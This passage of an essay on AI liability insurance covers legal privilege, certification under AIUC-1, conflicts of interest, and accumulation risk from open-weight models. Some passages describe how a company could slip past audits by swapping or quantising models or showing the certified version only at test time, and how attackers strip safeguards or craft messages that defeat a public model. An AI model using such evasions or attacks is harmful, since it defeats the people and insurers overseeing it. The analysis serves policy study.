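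Insurers could have required clients to use the services, but they feared losing business to less demanding rivals. One broker described insurers dropping questions from their application forms whenever a new competitor appeared. Talesh calls the result symbolic regulation, in which insurers look like regulators to the public but do little to improve security.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to vague civil rights laws. They wrote anti-discrimination policies and procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Judges and customers could likewise treat an AI certificate as proof of care without asking what the auditor had tested.

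Talesh's conclusion is probably too harsh for cyber insurance today. Most of his dated interviews on these points are from 2019, and the 10% figure is an estimate by people in the business. After the ransomware losses, insurers made multi-factor authentication and monitoring software conditions of cover. Talesh also found that clients readily use the lawyers, investigators and publicists that insurers supply after an attack, when the need is obvious and the policy covers most of the bill. The problem before an attack seems to be partly price and trust, which insurers can change.

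### Lessons that lawyers keep out of writing

After an accident, an insurer can learn which precautions failed only if somebody records the failures and shares the record. In the United States, people who sue a company can normally demand its internal documents, but attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer and can extend to consultants the lawyer hires. A company that suffers a cyberattack therefore often calls a lawyer first and has the lawyer hire the investigators.

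*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) and *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describe what happens next. Both rely on the same 69 interviews, conducted from 2020 to 2022 with 28 lawyers, 20 technical specialists, 16 people from insurance and five others, so neither independently confirms the other. The researchers also mapped the law firms and investigators that 24 insurers recommend to clients, and asked interviewees and other practitioners to correct their findings.

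Of the 23 lawyers in the main group, none always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Many became more cautious after a 2020 ruling that the bank Capital One had to hand over a report on its data breach. Some lawyers did not want written recommendations either. If an expert lists nine improvements and the company makes three, a later victim can use the other six as evidence of negligence.

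Insurers therefore learn little from the claims they pay. One of the largest American cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims, according to Woods and colleagues. Most insurers get a phone call from the lawyer instead, which one compared to a "game of telephone". Underwriters complained about this, but insurers as a whole mostly accept it, because they also pay when a client loses a lawsuit.

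The interviews cannot show how common each practice is, and the researchers did not measure whether companies that received no report were attacked again. Most of the lawyers thought companies followed spoken advice just as well as written advice. Some also pointed out that investigators' recommendations can be generic, or a way to sell more services.

Lawyers could do the same after an AI accident. Suppose a poisoned customer sues the heating shop, and the shop's lawyer hires an expert who traces the bad advice to the data a hobbyist used to fine-tune the model. If the expert reports only by phone, other shops that downloaded the hobbyist's model will keep using it. A closed provider might hear similar complaints from several customers, but nobody collects complaints about a hobbyist's model. Outsiders could reproduce the fault from the public weights, but only if they knew which question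 to ask.

Privilege also affects tests done before any accident. One lawyer told the researchers about instructing security testers to "just keep this in draft form" after a test with terrible results. AI insurers often require red teaming, and a company could meet that requirement while keeping bad results in draft. To learn anything, an insurer has to ask for the results, since a statement that the test took place proves very little.

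### One certified model, three possible changes

The heating shop could pass its certification in January with an unmodified open-weight model. In March its programmer might swap the model for a newer one from another developer, fine-tune it on the shop's customer emails, or quantise it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantising usually changes the answers only slightly, but nobody can be sure which answers have changed without testing.

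All three are routine, and the programmer may not connect any of them with the shop's insurance. The table shows which requirements would reveal the change.

| Requirement | Swapped model | Fine-tuned model | Quantised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the model on the yearly application | At renewal | At renewal, if the form asks about modifications | At renewal, if the form asks about modifications |
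| Check the developer's signature on the file | No, if the new file is also signed | Yes, if the shop repeats the check on the altered file | Yes, unless the developer signed a quantised version |
| Compare the file's checksum with the certified one | Yes | Not if the changes are in a separate file | Not if the software rounds the weights while loading them |
| Report significant changes | Yes, if the shop reports it | Yes, if the shop reports it | Only if the shop considers it significant |
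| Pass quarterly tests | Only if the tested answers get worse | Only if the tested answers get worse | Only if the tested answers get worse |
| Keep logs of conversations | Only if the log identifies the model | Only if the log identifies the model and any added files | Only if the log records how the software loaded the model |

The checksum looks like the strongest of these, but it misses two kinds of change. Programmers often store the results of fine-tuning in a small add-on file, which the software combines with the original weights when it runs the model. Some software can also quantise a model as it loads it into memory. Neither changes the original file, so its checksum still matches. An auditor would have to check the add-on files and the loading settings as well as the weights.

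Quarterly tests check for bad answers, so they could in principle catch any change that matters. Their weakness is sample size. Suppose the certified model recommends leaving a heater on in one of every 1,000 conversations about heaters, and the fine-tuned model does so in one of every 100. If the tester asks 100 questions about heaters, the fine-tuned model has a 37% chance of answering them all safely. With 300 questions, that chance falls to 5%. But the certified model then has a 26% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer, so a tester who failed every system for a single mistake would fail about a quarter of unchanged systems.

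Quarterly tests also catch problems late. A change made at a random point in the quarter goes untested for about six and a half weeks on average. If the shop has 20 conversations a day about heaters, the fine-tuned model will give about nine dangerous answers in that time.

Other requirements don't reveal that a company has changed its model, but they still work after the change. If the assistant needs an employee's approval to cancel orders, a new model will need that approval too. A rule that sends every question about carbon monoxide to a person will also still work, as long as ordinary software, not the model, applies it. When a company changes its models often, limits like these may protect an insurer better than evidence about a particular model.

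The shop's January answers were true when it gave them, so the insurer may not be able to cancel the policy for a false statement, as Travelers did. It would need a clause about later conduct. The insurer Columbia used one when it tried to avoid paying for a data breach at Cottage Health, according to Inside Privacy's *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage Because of Purported Misstatements*. The clause excluded losses from a failure "to continuously implement" the controls named in the application. For AI, a strict reading of such a clause could do harm, because a shop that replaced its model to fix a known fault would risk losing its cover, while one that kept the faulty model would not. Requiring the shop to report the change within a few days and repeat the tests would avoid this problem.

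### Remedies

Even Trout asks whether outside verification of AI will turn into "box-ticking exercises". He and others have proposed several ways to prevent this. There is no published evidence that any of these proposals has reduced losses from AI, so the case for each depends on reasoning and on experience elsewhere.

AIUC-1 already requires quarterly outside testing, which is better than a yearly form because a company cannot pass by ticking a box. But a company that hosts its own model and knows the test date could load the certified version for the test and switch back afterward. Testers can prevent this for a public chatbot by asking their questions on the company's website at random times, as ordinary customers, but not for an assistant that only staff can use. Private roof inspections in Alabama suggest that outside checks can add something, though a roof, unlike a model, rarely changes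 between inspections.

**Automated evidence.** Software on the shop's server could send the insurer a record of the weights, add-on files and settings each time the assistant starts. If it worked properly, this would reveal all three of the programmer's changes within a day or so, but the insurer would still have to order a test to find out whether the assistant had become more dangerous. The shop could also falsify the record, because it controls the server. Some server chips can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, which is much harder to forge, but a small shop is unlikely to own one.

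A continuous record also gives an insurer more grounds for refusing a claim and victims more evidence to use in court, so Talesh's risk manager would have had good reason to reject it.

**Audits with time to fix faults.** An insurer could address that fear by promising not to cancel the policy or refuse claims because of a fault it finds, as long as the company fixes the fault within a set period, such as 30 days. Companies would then have less reason to hide problems from the auditor. But if being caught never has consequences, a company can put off a precaution until an auditor notices. The insurer could therefore limit the promise to faults that the company reports itself or could not reasonably have known about. It would also need an exception for urgent dangers, because an assistant that gives lethal advice should not keep running for 30 days.

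Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require structured incident reports from investigators before settling major claims.

Insurers could in principle require clients to share investigators' reports on attacks. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of one foreign insurer that refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and of another that had drafted a policy requiring clients to hand over every report. But their interviewees also said that insurers feared losing customers if they insisted. Sharing a report might also destroy its legal protection, and the insurer could then end up paying for a resulting lawsuit. Woods and colleagues suggest starting with minor incidents, since few of them end in court. Schwarcz and colleagues want the law to keep investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer took part, and in return to require companies to disclose specified facts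 about each attack.

Medicine offers some evidence that studying claims records can help prevent harm. Trout and colleagues credit the Closed Claims Project, which pooled American malpractice claims, with best practices that helped cut deaths sharply. Insurers don't yet have enough AI claims to do the same.

### Who loses when an insurer refuses a claim

An insurer can easily punish a false answer by refusing to pay, but liability insurance also pays people whom the client has harmed. If the insurer cancels the policy, it no longer owes them anything. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the agreement between Travelers and ICS made no cover available "to any person or entity" for past, present or future claims. That case involved a ransomware attack, and there is no sign that outsiders went unpaid. The same terms applied to an AI policy could leave a poisoned customer able to claim only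 from the shop.

The small firm in the first section, with $600,000 in assets and a possible $5 million of harm, has little reason to fear cancellation. Its victims would lose far more, though they never saw the firm's insurance application. They receive the full $5 million if the insurer pays, but at most $600,000 if it cancels the policy because the firm falsely claimed on that application to have a safety control.

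The ability to cancel also weakens the insurer's reason to check. It would charge this firm $50,000 a year on the assumption that the control exists. If it can cancel whenever the control turns out to be missing, an undetected lie costs it very little, and its least expensive approach is to accept every answer and investigate after an accident.

A law could instead require the insurer to pay the victims and then recover what it can from the firm. The EU has taken this approach to car insurance, where a driver's false statement to the insurer does not generally defeat an injured person's claim. Under this rule, the insurer in this example would collect $50,000 a year from the lying firm, pay out $100,000 a year on average, and recover $12,000 of it. It would lose $38,000 a year on every such firm, which would give it a reason to find out whether the control exists before selling the policy.

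## Whose interests would insurers' AI standards serve?

A company can follow an insurer's requirement and still make nobody safer if whoever wrote it had other interests in mind. Political scientists call a public agency captured when it serves the industry it regulates. Insurers and certifiers are supposed to make money, so private rules need a different test. A private rule is captured if it favors the firms that write it, or the firms that must follow it, at the expense of customers, competitors or victims.

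Commercial interests have swayed the US electrical code, which the insurer-founded National Fire Protection Association drafts. In 1980 the association considered approving plastic pipe for electric cables. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers broke none of the association's rules, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to their actions.

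AI insurance is too new for anyone to have documented a comparable case. The evidence so far comes from incentives, insurers' own descriptions of their products, and experience elsewhere.

### AIUC's stake in its own standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has the most obvious conflict of interest. As the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC's staff also help clients fix shortcomings before the tests, so AIUC tests systems that it helped to prepare.

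Clients also choose their auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser adds that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the client largely decides what the audit covers. The heating-equipment shop could submit the assistant that answers questions and leave out the tool that cancels orders.

Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. *Ratings Reform* (2011), an article in the Harvard Business Law Review, blames the inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis partly on this arrangement, and also on the lack of competition among agencies and the fact that investors could hardly ever sue them. The think tank PPI disagrees, arguing that ratings paid for by issuers give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even in the crisis, better-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than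 worse-rated ones.

PPI's evidence shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could have done so while grading every security too high. Leniency does more harm to an AI certificate, because a company either has one or doesn't. If the certifier passes weak systems, buyers have no ranking to help them tell these from strong ones.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a financial reason to be honest. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, Rajiv Dattani says that AIUC is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers pay AIUC according to the profit on those policies, so large losses cut its income. His co-founder Rune Kvist adds that insurers would stop working with AIUC after heavy losses, which would put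 it out of business.

AIUC has a weaker incentive to prevent claims than an insurer has. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, notes that a licensed insurer such as Beazley pays the claims, while AIUC risks only its commission. Certified companies also pay AIUC directly, and Kvist broadly confirmed that the price is five to six figures a year.

AIUC has not published its contracts with insurers, so these figures are invented. A client pays AIUC $50,000 for certification and the insurer a $100,000 premium. AIUC gets 15% of the premium as commission, plus 20% of any profit the insurer makes on AIUC's clients as a group. Expected claims are $60,000 a year from a sound system and $110,000 from a weak one.

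| AIUC's decision | Effect on AIUC's income | Effect on the insurer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies a sound system | +$70,000 | +$20,000 |
| Certifies a weak system | +$60,000 | –$20,000 |
| Turns the weak system away | $0 | $0 |

The insurer would rather lose the weak client, but AIUC earns $60,000 by keeping it. Keeping the client costs the insurer $20,000, while AIUC loses only $5,000 through the profit share.

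Kvist's point that insurers could walk away is stronger. If AIUC has 100 such clients, it earns about $7 million a year, so a lenient decision that raises the chance of losing the insurer by one percentage point costs it an expected $70,000, which is more than it gains. The founders' defence therefore holds if the insurer watches AIUC closely and can easily replace it. AIUC also has a reason to be strict when a client would rather fix its system than leave, because a sound client is worth $10,000 more.

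The defence fails for companies that buy the certificate without the insurance. AIUC collects its fee from them and loses no commission if their systems cause harm, although a scandal would still damage its reputation. These customers could become common. Dattani expects that almost every valuable use of AI will need outside testing, but many won't need insurance.

Contributors to AIUC's standard include some of the companies AIUC certifies, university researchers, security start-ups and large corporate customers such as JPMorgan Chase. The auditing firm Sensiba mentions a consortium of more than 250 security leaders. Corporate customers have good reason to want a demanding standard, since they suffer when a supplier's agent leaks data, but they have less reason to care about harm to others, such as the shop's poisoned customer.

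AIUC also has ties to the closed-model developer Anthropic. Kvist was Anthropic's first product hire, according to Fortune (2025), Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC, and Anthropic's deputy security chief helps shape the standard. There is little sign that these ties have tilted the requirements. A standard written to favor closed models would probably make self-hosting companies prove that their model files are genuine, but AIUC-1 makes that check optional. However, its advice to review a model supplier's certifications and references suits Anthropic better than an unknown fine-tuner. Trout and colleagues also note that AIUC-1 has no controls for model providers, so only companies further down the supply chain have to comply. This may simply be because AIUC wrote the standard for those companies.

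The British certifier BSI now offers certification to AIUC-1 as BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and the Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies add the certification to their entries in its public registry. But AIUC still decides who may audit. Certifiers for ISO 42001, the international AI management standard, have to satisfy independent accreditation bodies. BSI says that a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for those certifiers, at a time when AI developers themselves provide many of the assurance services sold in Britain. AIUC could reduce its conflict of interest by letting an independent accreditation body approve its auditors.

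In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC did not try to make its standard compulsory. It urged financial institutions to use qualified outside assessors for some high-risk systems, which would bring AIUC business, but said the rules need not prescribe any particular certification framework.

*The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026) explains that the insurance firm Armilla relies on outside assessments, including evidence from ISO 42001. Armilla also tests systems itself. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, objects to this kind of testing because evidence isn't independent when the tester also sells the insurance. He wants a separate body to assess companies for insurers, as rating agencies assess borrowers for lenders. That would remove the conflict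 Proeve worries about, but if the companies being rated paid the new body, it would have the same conflict of interest as rating agencies.

### Weil's case for insurers over auditors

The same question has come up in American legislation on frontier developers. Several proposals would have independent verification organisations (IVOs) check them. IVOs are private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot program with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court.

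Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that these schemes repeat the rating agencies' mistake. Developers would choose and pay the IVO that certifies them, so an IVO that wanted to keep their business would be lenient. The government could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but it would need technical expertise to recognize leniency, and the schemes rely on private bodies because the government lacks that expertise.

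Weil would make frontier developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO, or hire an outside firm, and it would pay if they were wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed ordinary conduct rules, but it would not have to judge which models were safe.

Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers now pay to test their products. Weil answers that it earned its authority while it still worked for fire insurers. He thinks the present system survives because the people who buy an electrical product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they insist on safe ones. Much of the harm from AI would fall on people who never bought or used the system, and their preferences don't affect its sales. (Weil has worked with AIUC's staff, as one of the contributors to Trout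 and colleagues' report.)

Weil's argument is strongest on who bears the cost of a mistake. But developers would choose their insurers too, and could shop for a lenient one. He answers that a lenient insurer would pay more in claims. In cyber insurance this took years, and reinsurance reduces what a lenient insurer loses. Weil accepts that bearing risk isn't enough to make insurers careful, so he wants them to have adequate capital and developers to bear part of each loss.

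He also concedes that if a catastrophe were too large for insurers to pay for, they would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. For such risks he would keep public oversight, make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones.

AIUC depends on fees from the companies it certifies, as an IVO does, but like an insurer it earns less when they cause losses. Its clients buy cover voluntarily, so a company that dislikes its requirements can leave without finding another insurer.

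Under Weil's proposal, an insurer would reassess the risk and the premium when a developer moved from a closed service to an open-weight release. The insurer might charge more because the developer gives up control of the model. But the insurer pays only what the developer legally owes, and the loss of control also makes the developer harder to sue successfully. The premium could therefore fall after a release that made harm more likely, unless lawmakers also changed the liability rules.

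### Cloud companies and closed-model providers

Insurers' rules could also favor companies whose evidence is convenient for insurers to use. The clearest example is Google Cloud's Risk Protection Program. Allianz (2021) announced the original policy, which it developed with Munich Re exclusively for Google Cloud customers. Beazley and Chubb joined the program in 2025.

According to Chubb's *Google Cloud Risk Protection Programme*, the customer runs a Google tool to check its cloud set-up, fixes the problems found, and sends Chubb the report. Chubb then issues a policy with broader cover through a "Google Endorsement". Hansen and Shokrai (2025), who both work for Google, add in *Expanding our Risk Protection Program with new insurance partners and AI coverage* that Beazley accepts a one-page statement from some customers instead of the usual application. The security chief of Etsy, an online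 marketplace, told them he sends his report to insurers by pressing one button.

The program also includes AI cover for "Google-related AI workloads". Google's announcement doesn't define the phrase, so it is unclear whether a company that runs Llama on Google's servers would qualify.

The insurers and Google present this as a saving for careful customers, and SiliconANGLE's *Chubb teams with Google Cloud to modernize cyber insurance* (2025) describes discounts based on a company's actual security. The Stack's *Beazley and Chubb join Munich Re in “risk protection program”* presents it as part of Google's drive to handle all of a business's cloud security. Both can be true, since a company that moves its systems elsewhere gives up the quick application and may give up the better terms.

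None of this shows that insurers charge more to companies that host their own models. The Google tool reports how a customer has configured its cloud, not what the customer asks an AI model or how the model answers. Trout and colleagues do want model providers to supply usage records. Their contributors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, who joined as individuals and need not agree with every recommendation. But Trout and colleagues present provider-supplied records as a future stage of the market, so it is a prediction that these records will become the normal proof of safety and make insurance more expensive for self-hosting companies.

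A price gap would not prove capture. If self-hosting companies had claims 10% higher than similar companies using closed models, a 10% surcharge would be fair, but a 50% surcharge would be hard to justify, especially if the insurer refused to look at equivalent records from the self-hosting companies. No insurer has published claims by type of hosting, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a surcharge was fair.

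Insurers could avoid much of the problem by specifying which records they need, regardless of who holds them. Trout and colleagues mention emerging formats that log each tool an agent uses, each human approval and each time a safeguard stops the agent. Software on a company's own server can produce such a log as easily as a provider can. An independent auditor would still have to check samples of it, which costs money, but the company would not need to switch to a closed model.

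The largest developers may escape insurers' rules. Dawson and Wahl summarize a paper in which Miranda Bogen and Tina Park of the Center for Democracy & Technology observe that frontier developers may be able to pay for their own losses without insurance, while smaller organizations may not. In that case, insurers would mainly write rules for the developers' customers and smaller competitors.

Insurers also have a strong reason to want their clients to use different models, because dependence on the same few creates accumulation risk, the danger of many claims from one cause. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over 80% of the enterprise market for models reached through a provider's service, not counting models that companies host themselves. They suggest that companies could reduce the risk by spreading their use across more models, including the many open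 ones.

Suppose an insurer has 270 clients that depend on the same provider, and a faulty update leads one in ten of them to claim $250,000. The insurer pays $6.75 million. If 90 of those clients had used a variety of open-weight models instead, it would have paid $4.5 million. The $2.25 million difference gives the insurer a reason to offer those 90 clients a discount.

The discount makes sense only if the open-weight models differ from one another. If all 90 companies run the same version of Qwen, a flaw in its weights affects them all.

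Trout and colleagues write that insurers currently manage dependence on providers with low limits and exclusions, for example for large outages at a model provider. Leung and colleagues found no such exclusion in public policy wording, so insurers may be using them privately. Low limits and exclusions protect insurers but don't reward anyone for choosing a different model, and no insurer is known to offer a discount for doing so.

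### Agreements between insurers

Insurers could also write rules together. Trout and colleagues expect common standards to create "tacit minimum thresholds", below which every underwriter would consider a company uninsurable. They urge insurers to agree on standard definitions and, for now, to exclude losses from failures at model providers.

Coordination would let insurers demand more without losing customers to laxer rivals, a loss that cyber insurers feared. But if all insurers adopt the same threshold, a company that fails it cannot get cover from any of them. If the threshold requires evidence from a model provider, every company that hosts its own model fails it, however safe its system is.

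In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it. Congress removed the exemption for health insurance in 2021. For other lines, it helps insurers share claims data and use common policy forms, which small insurers could not easily produce alone.

Insurers' exemption from federal antitrust law does not cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation. In the 1980s, several states accused insurers and reinsurers of conspiring to force ISO to narrow its standard liability policy, for instance by excluding pollution. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court held that insurers do not commit a boycott merely by agreeing on the terms they will accept, but that refusing unrelated business to pressure someone into accepting those terms can be one. The Court let part of the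 case proceed, and the parties later settled. On this reasoning, reinsurers would probably keep the exemption if they agreed to reinsure liability policies only when those policies excluded AI losses. They would probably lose it if they also refused to reinsure an insurer's fire policies until it added the exclusion.

The exemption is also limited to insurance itself. In *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979), the Supreme Court held that it did not cover an insurer's contracts with pharmacies. It probably wouldn't cover an agreement between insurers and a cloud company about whose records to accept, and it might not cover a certification scheme sold to companies that buy no insurance. An agreement outside the exemption can still be legal. A court would ask whether it harmed competition more than it helped, and a shared safety standard can often pass that test. The EU let its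 exemption for insurers expire in 2017, so insurers there are subject to ordinary competition rules.

Antitrust law protects competition, so it would do little for victims if every insurer adopted the same weak standard. Such a standard could also make it harder for victims to win in court. Trout and colleagues note that a widely used standard influences what judges and juries regard as reasonable care, and that legislatures could go further by giving certified companies a legal defence. An insurer would then pay fewer claims even if its clients caused as much harm as before. Weil criticizes such defences because they give companies a reason to qualify but little reason to do more. Trout and colleagues accept that lawmakers might give legal force to a standard that turns out to be unrelated to risk or easy to game.

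### What insurance regulators can check

A US federal agency that writes a safety rule generally has to publish a draft, consider public comments and defend the result in court. AIUC publishes its standard and consults its contributors, but has no similar duty to the public. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens when a certified company fails a quarterly test. But Trout and colleagues recommend giving companies time to fix faults and be tested again.

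UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, argues that AI standards earn public trust when many kinds of stakeholders agree on them. But that process is slow. Trout and colleagues estimate that ISO revises its AI management standard about every five years, while AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter. AIUC could publish drafts and its reasons for rejecting comments without slowing its revisions much, and it could let an outside panel hear appeals from companies that fail to meet the standard.

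State insurance regulators can deal with only part of this. They license insurers and agents, check that insurers can pay claims, investigate unfair treatment of policyholders, and review the wording of many policies. State laws also generally forbid premiums that are excessive, too low to cover expected claims, or unfairly discriminatory (different for the same risk).

The last rule could help a company that hosts its own model. Where an insurer has to file its rates, a regulator could ask for evidence that a surcharge for self-hosting reflects higher expected claims. But surplus lines insurers mostly don't file their rates.

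Regulators have so far concentrated on how insurers themselves use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) review four surveys of car, home, life and health insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The surveys cover topics such as claims handling, marketing and pricing, but not what insurers require of business customers that use AI.

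Insurance regulators have no general power to decide whether an AI safety standard works, whether it suits open-weight models, or whether its author consulted the right people. They can supervise AIUC as an insurance agent, but its certification business is not insurance. Weil sees the government's limited role as an advantage because regulators wouldn't need to understand AI, but he may underestimate what solvency supervision involves. To judge whether an insurer has set aside enough money for AI claims, a regulator needs some idea of how large those claims could be.

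Better data would help regulators and outsiders see whom the standards serve. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers report how many AI policies they sell, the premiums and the loss ratios, as American cyber insurers already do for cyber policies. If the reports also recorded whether each client was certified and whether it hosted its own model, researchers could check whether certified companies had fewer losses and whether self-hosting companies paid more than their claims justified.

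## Which users and harms would insurers fail to reach?

An insurer can influence only people who buy insurance or deal with someone who does. Anyone can download an open-weight model anonymously, so some of its users have neither a provider nor an insurer.

There seems to be no reliable count of these users by type. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of them on ordinary home computers. Download figures don't help much, because an automated system may download the same file a hundred times and one copy can serve thousands of customers. The table is therefore an inference from who normally buys insurance.

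| User | Why it might have an insurer | What weakens the insurer's hold |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated firm, such as a law firm | It often can't practise without liability cover | Rules that protect its clients can limit the insurer's penalties |
| Small business | Landlords, lenders and customers ask for cover | Insurers rarely inspect it, and its policy may exclude AI |
| Large company | It buys cover for its largest losses | It can insure itself against the rest |
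| University | It needs cover for staff, students and buildings | Researchers install models without telling the insurance office |
| Hobbyist | Home insurance | Home insurers don't ask about AI models |
| Developer abroad | Local law or local customers | It may need no cover in the country where the harm occurs |
| Person who intends harm | None | Nobody can insure a crime they plan to commit |

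Insurers have the most influence over regulated firms. Solicitors in England and Wales must carry professional indemnity insurance, so a law firm that runs an open-weight model to keep client papers in-house has to answer its insurer's questions or stop practising. However, to protect clients, the profession's compulsory policy terms stop the insurer from cancelling the policy over a false answer, which removes its easiest penalty.

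Self-hosting a model can occasionally make cover easier to get. CSIS reports that Axa XL's 2024 addition to its cyber policies covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT, because an underwriter can check more when the customer controls the model. A company running a downloaded model controls how it is used but knows little about its training, so it is unclear whether Axa XL would count the model as the company's own.

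Large companies often use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some technology risks since the 2010s. Trout expects captives to do little or nothing to make AI developers more careful. This hardly matters for ordinary accidents, because a company that bears its own losses already has a reason to prevent them. A captive may also pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, which can ask its own questions about that risk.

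Universities can sometimes insure each other. United Educators, for example, belongs to the American schools, colleges and universities that it insures. Such an insurer knows its members well, but it can't see what a doctoral student has installed on a laboratory computer.

Companies have the same problem with their staff. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. A model on an employee's laptop is harder to detect than a public service because it sends nothing to a provider. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models would push people toward unsupervised use. Strict insurance conditions could do the same. For example, if a policy requires quarterly tests of every model, an engineer has a reason not to report the one on his laptop.

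### People who intend harm

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a powerful open-weight model into four groups by skill and resources, from ordinary users to teams as well equipped as a developer. Only well-resourced groups have the computing power to modify the largest models, but one such group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version for people with no skill to use. Insurers would not prevent this even if they supervised every business that uses the original model.

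Liability law doesn't easily reach these people either. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that proving who caused a harm is hard when a malicious person comes between the developer and the victim.

Insurers can still influence the people criminals target. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after criminals imitated its executives on a video call. A crime insurer could require staff to phone back before any large transfer, which would work whichever model had made the video. Insurers have not yet focused on such crimes. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents, in which fraud with faked video or audio was the most frequent recent type. Only three of the insurance products they mapped expressly cover it, while seven cover gradual decline in a model's accuracy, for which the study found no incidents.

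Criminals' use of AI may also give small businesses a stronger reason to buy cyber insurance. CSIS describes a 2026 ransomware operation, JADEPUFFER, in which a person picked the target and an AI agent did the rest. When attacks cost almost nothing, criminals can target companies that were once not worth the effort. If those companies buy cyber insurance, the insurer can require them to keep backups.

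### One flaw in thousands of copies

Insurers rely on losses being mostly unrelated, as when a fire in one warehouse doesn't spread to others. But one faulty AI model can cause losses at many companies at once. Trout and colleagues think this accumulation risk is currently low for AI, or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly as companies use AI for more important work and come to depend on a few providers.

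A closed provider can withdraw a faulty update for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but a flaw in an open-weight model can remain in thousands of separate copies until each owner installs a fix.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients that use the same model, and each claim costs $100,000. In the closed case, 5% of the clients make a claim within a month, before the provider corrects the flaw. In the open-weight case, 0.5% of the clients that still have the flaw make a claim each month, so the total cost depends on how quickly clients install the fix.

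| Case | Claims cost in first month | Claims cost in first year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, fixed within a month | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Open-weight model, 10% of remaining copies fixed each month | $0.5 million | $3.6 million | $5 million |
| Open-weight model, 2% of remaining copies fixed each month | $0.5 million | $5.4 million | $25 million |

If clients install fixes reasonably promptly, the open-weight flaw costs the insurer as much in total as the closed provider's fault, but it is easier to bear because the insurer has time to react. If the insurer noticed the pattern after three months and got every client to install the fix, it would pay only about $1.4 million. To do that, it would need to know which clients run the model. If clients are slow to install the fix and the insurer doesn't notice the pattern, the flaw costs five times as much as the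 closed provider's fault.

Attackers can study a public model on their own computers until they find a message that defeats it. They could then send that message on the same day to every company that runs the model, leaving little time to respond. Nobody could switch the model off for all of those companies. But many companies fine-tune their copies or run them with different software, so the same message may not work everywhere.

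For now, a closed provider's failure is probably a greater danger to an insurer than a flaw in an open-weight model, because far more companies depend on each of the largest closed providers. That could change if businesses settled on one or two open-weight models. Nobody knows how many insured companies run each open-weight model, how fast they install fixes, or how often a flaw survives fine-tuning. No AI failure has yet caused enough claims to show which danger is greater.

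For slow losses, it also matters which kind of policy the client holds. An occurrence policy covers harm that happened during the policy year, even if the victim claims much later. A claims-made policy, such as Testudo's, covers claims that arrive while it is in force. An insurer that sells claims-made policies can stop covering a flawed open-weight model at the next renewal. Its clients would then pay for later claims themselves, including claims over advice their assistants had already given.

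Insurers could share accumulation losses with others, but the arrangements that Leung and colleagues compare mostly suit closed models. Insurers could sell catastrophe bonds and keep the investors' money if a specified event happened. Leung and colleagues suggest events such as an outage, the withdrawal of an update, or the suspension of a model, but a flaw in downloaded weights may cause none of these. Leung and colleagues expect companies in the same line of business to form mutual pools sooner. A group of hospitals that ran the same open-weight model could define a covered failure for themselves and pay each other's claims.

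### Losses beyond private insurance

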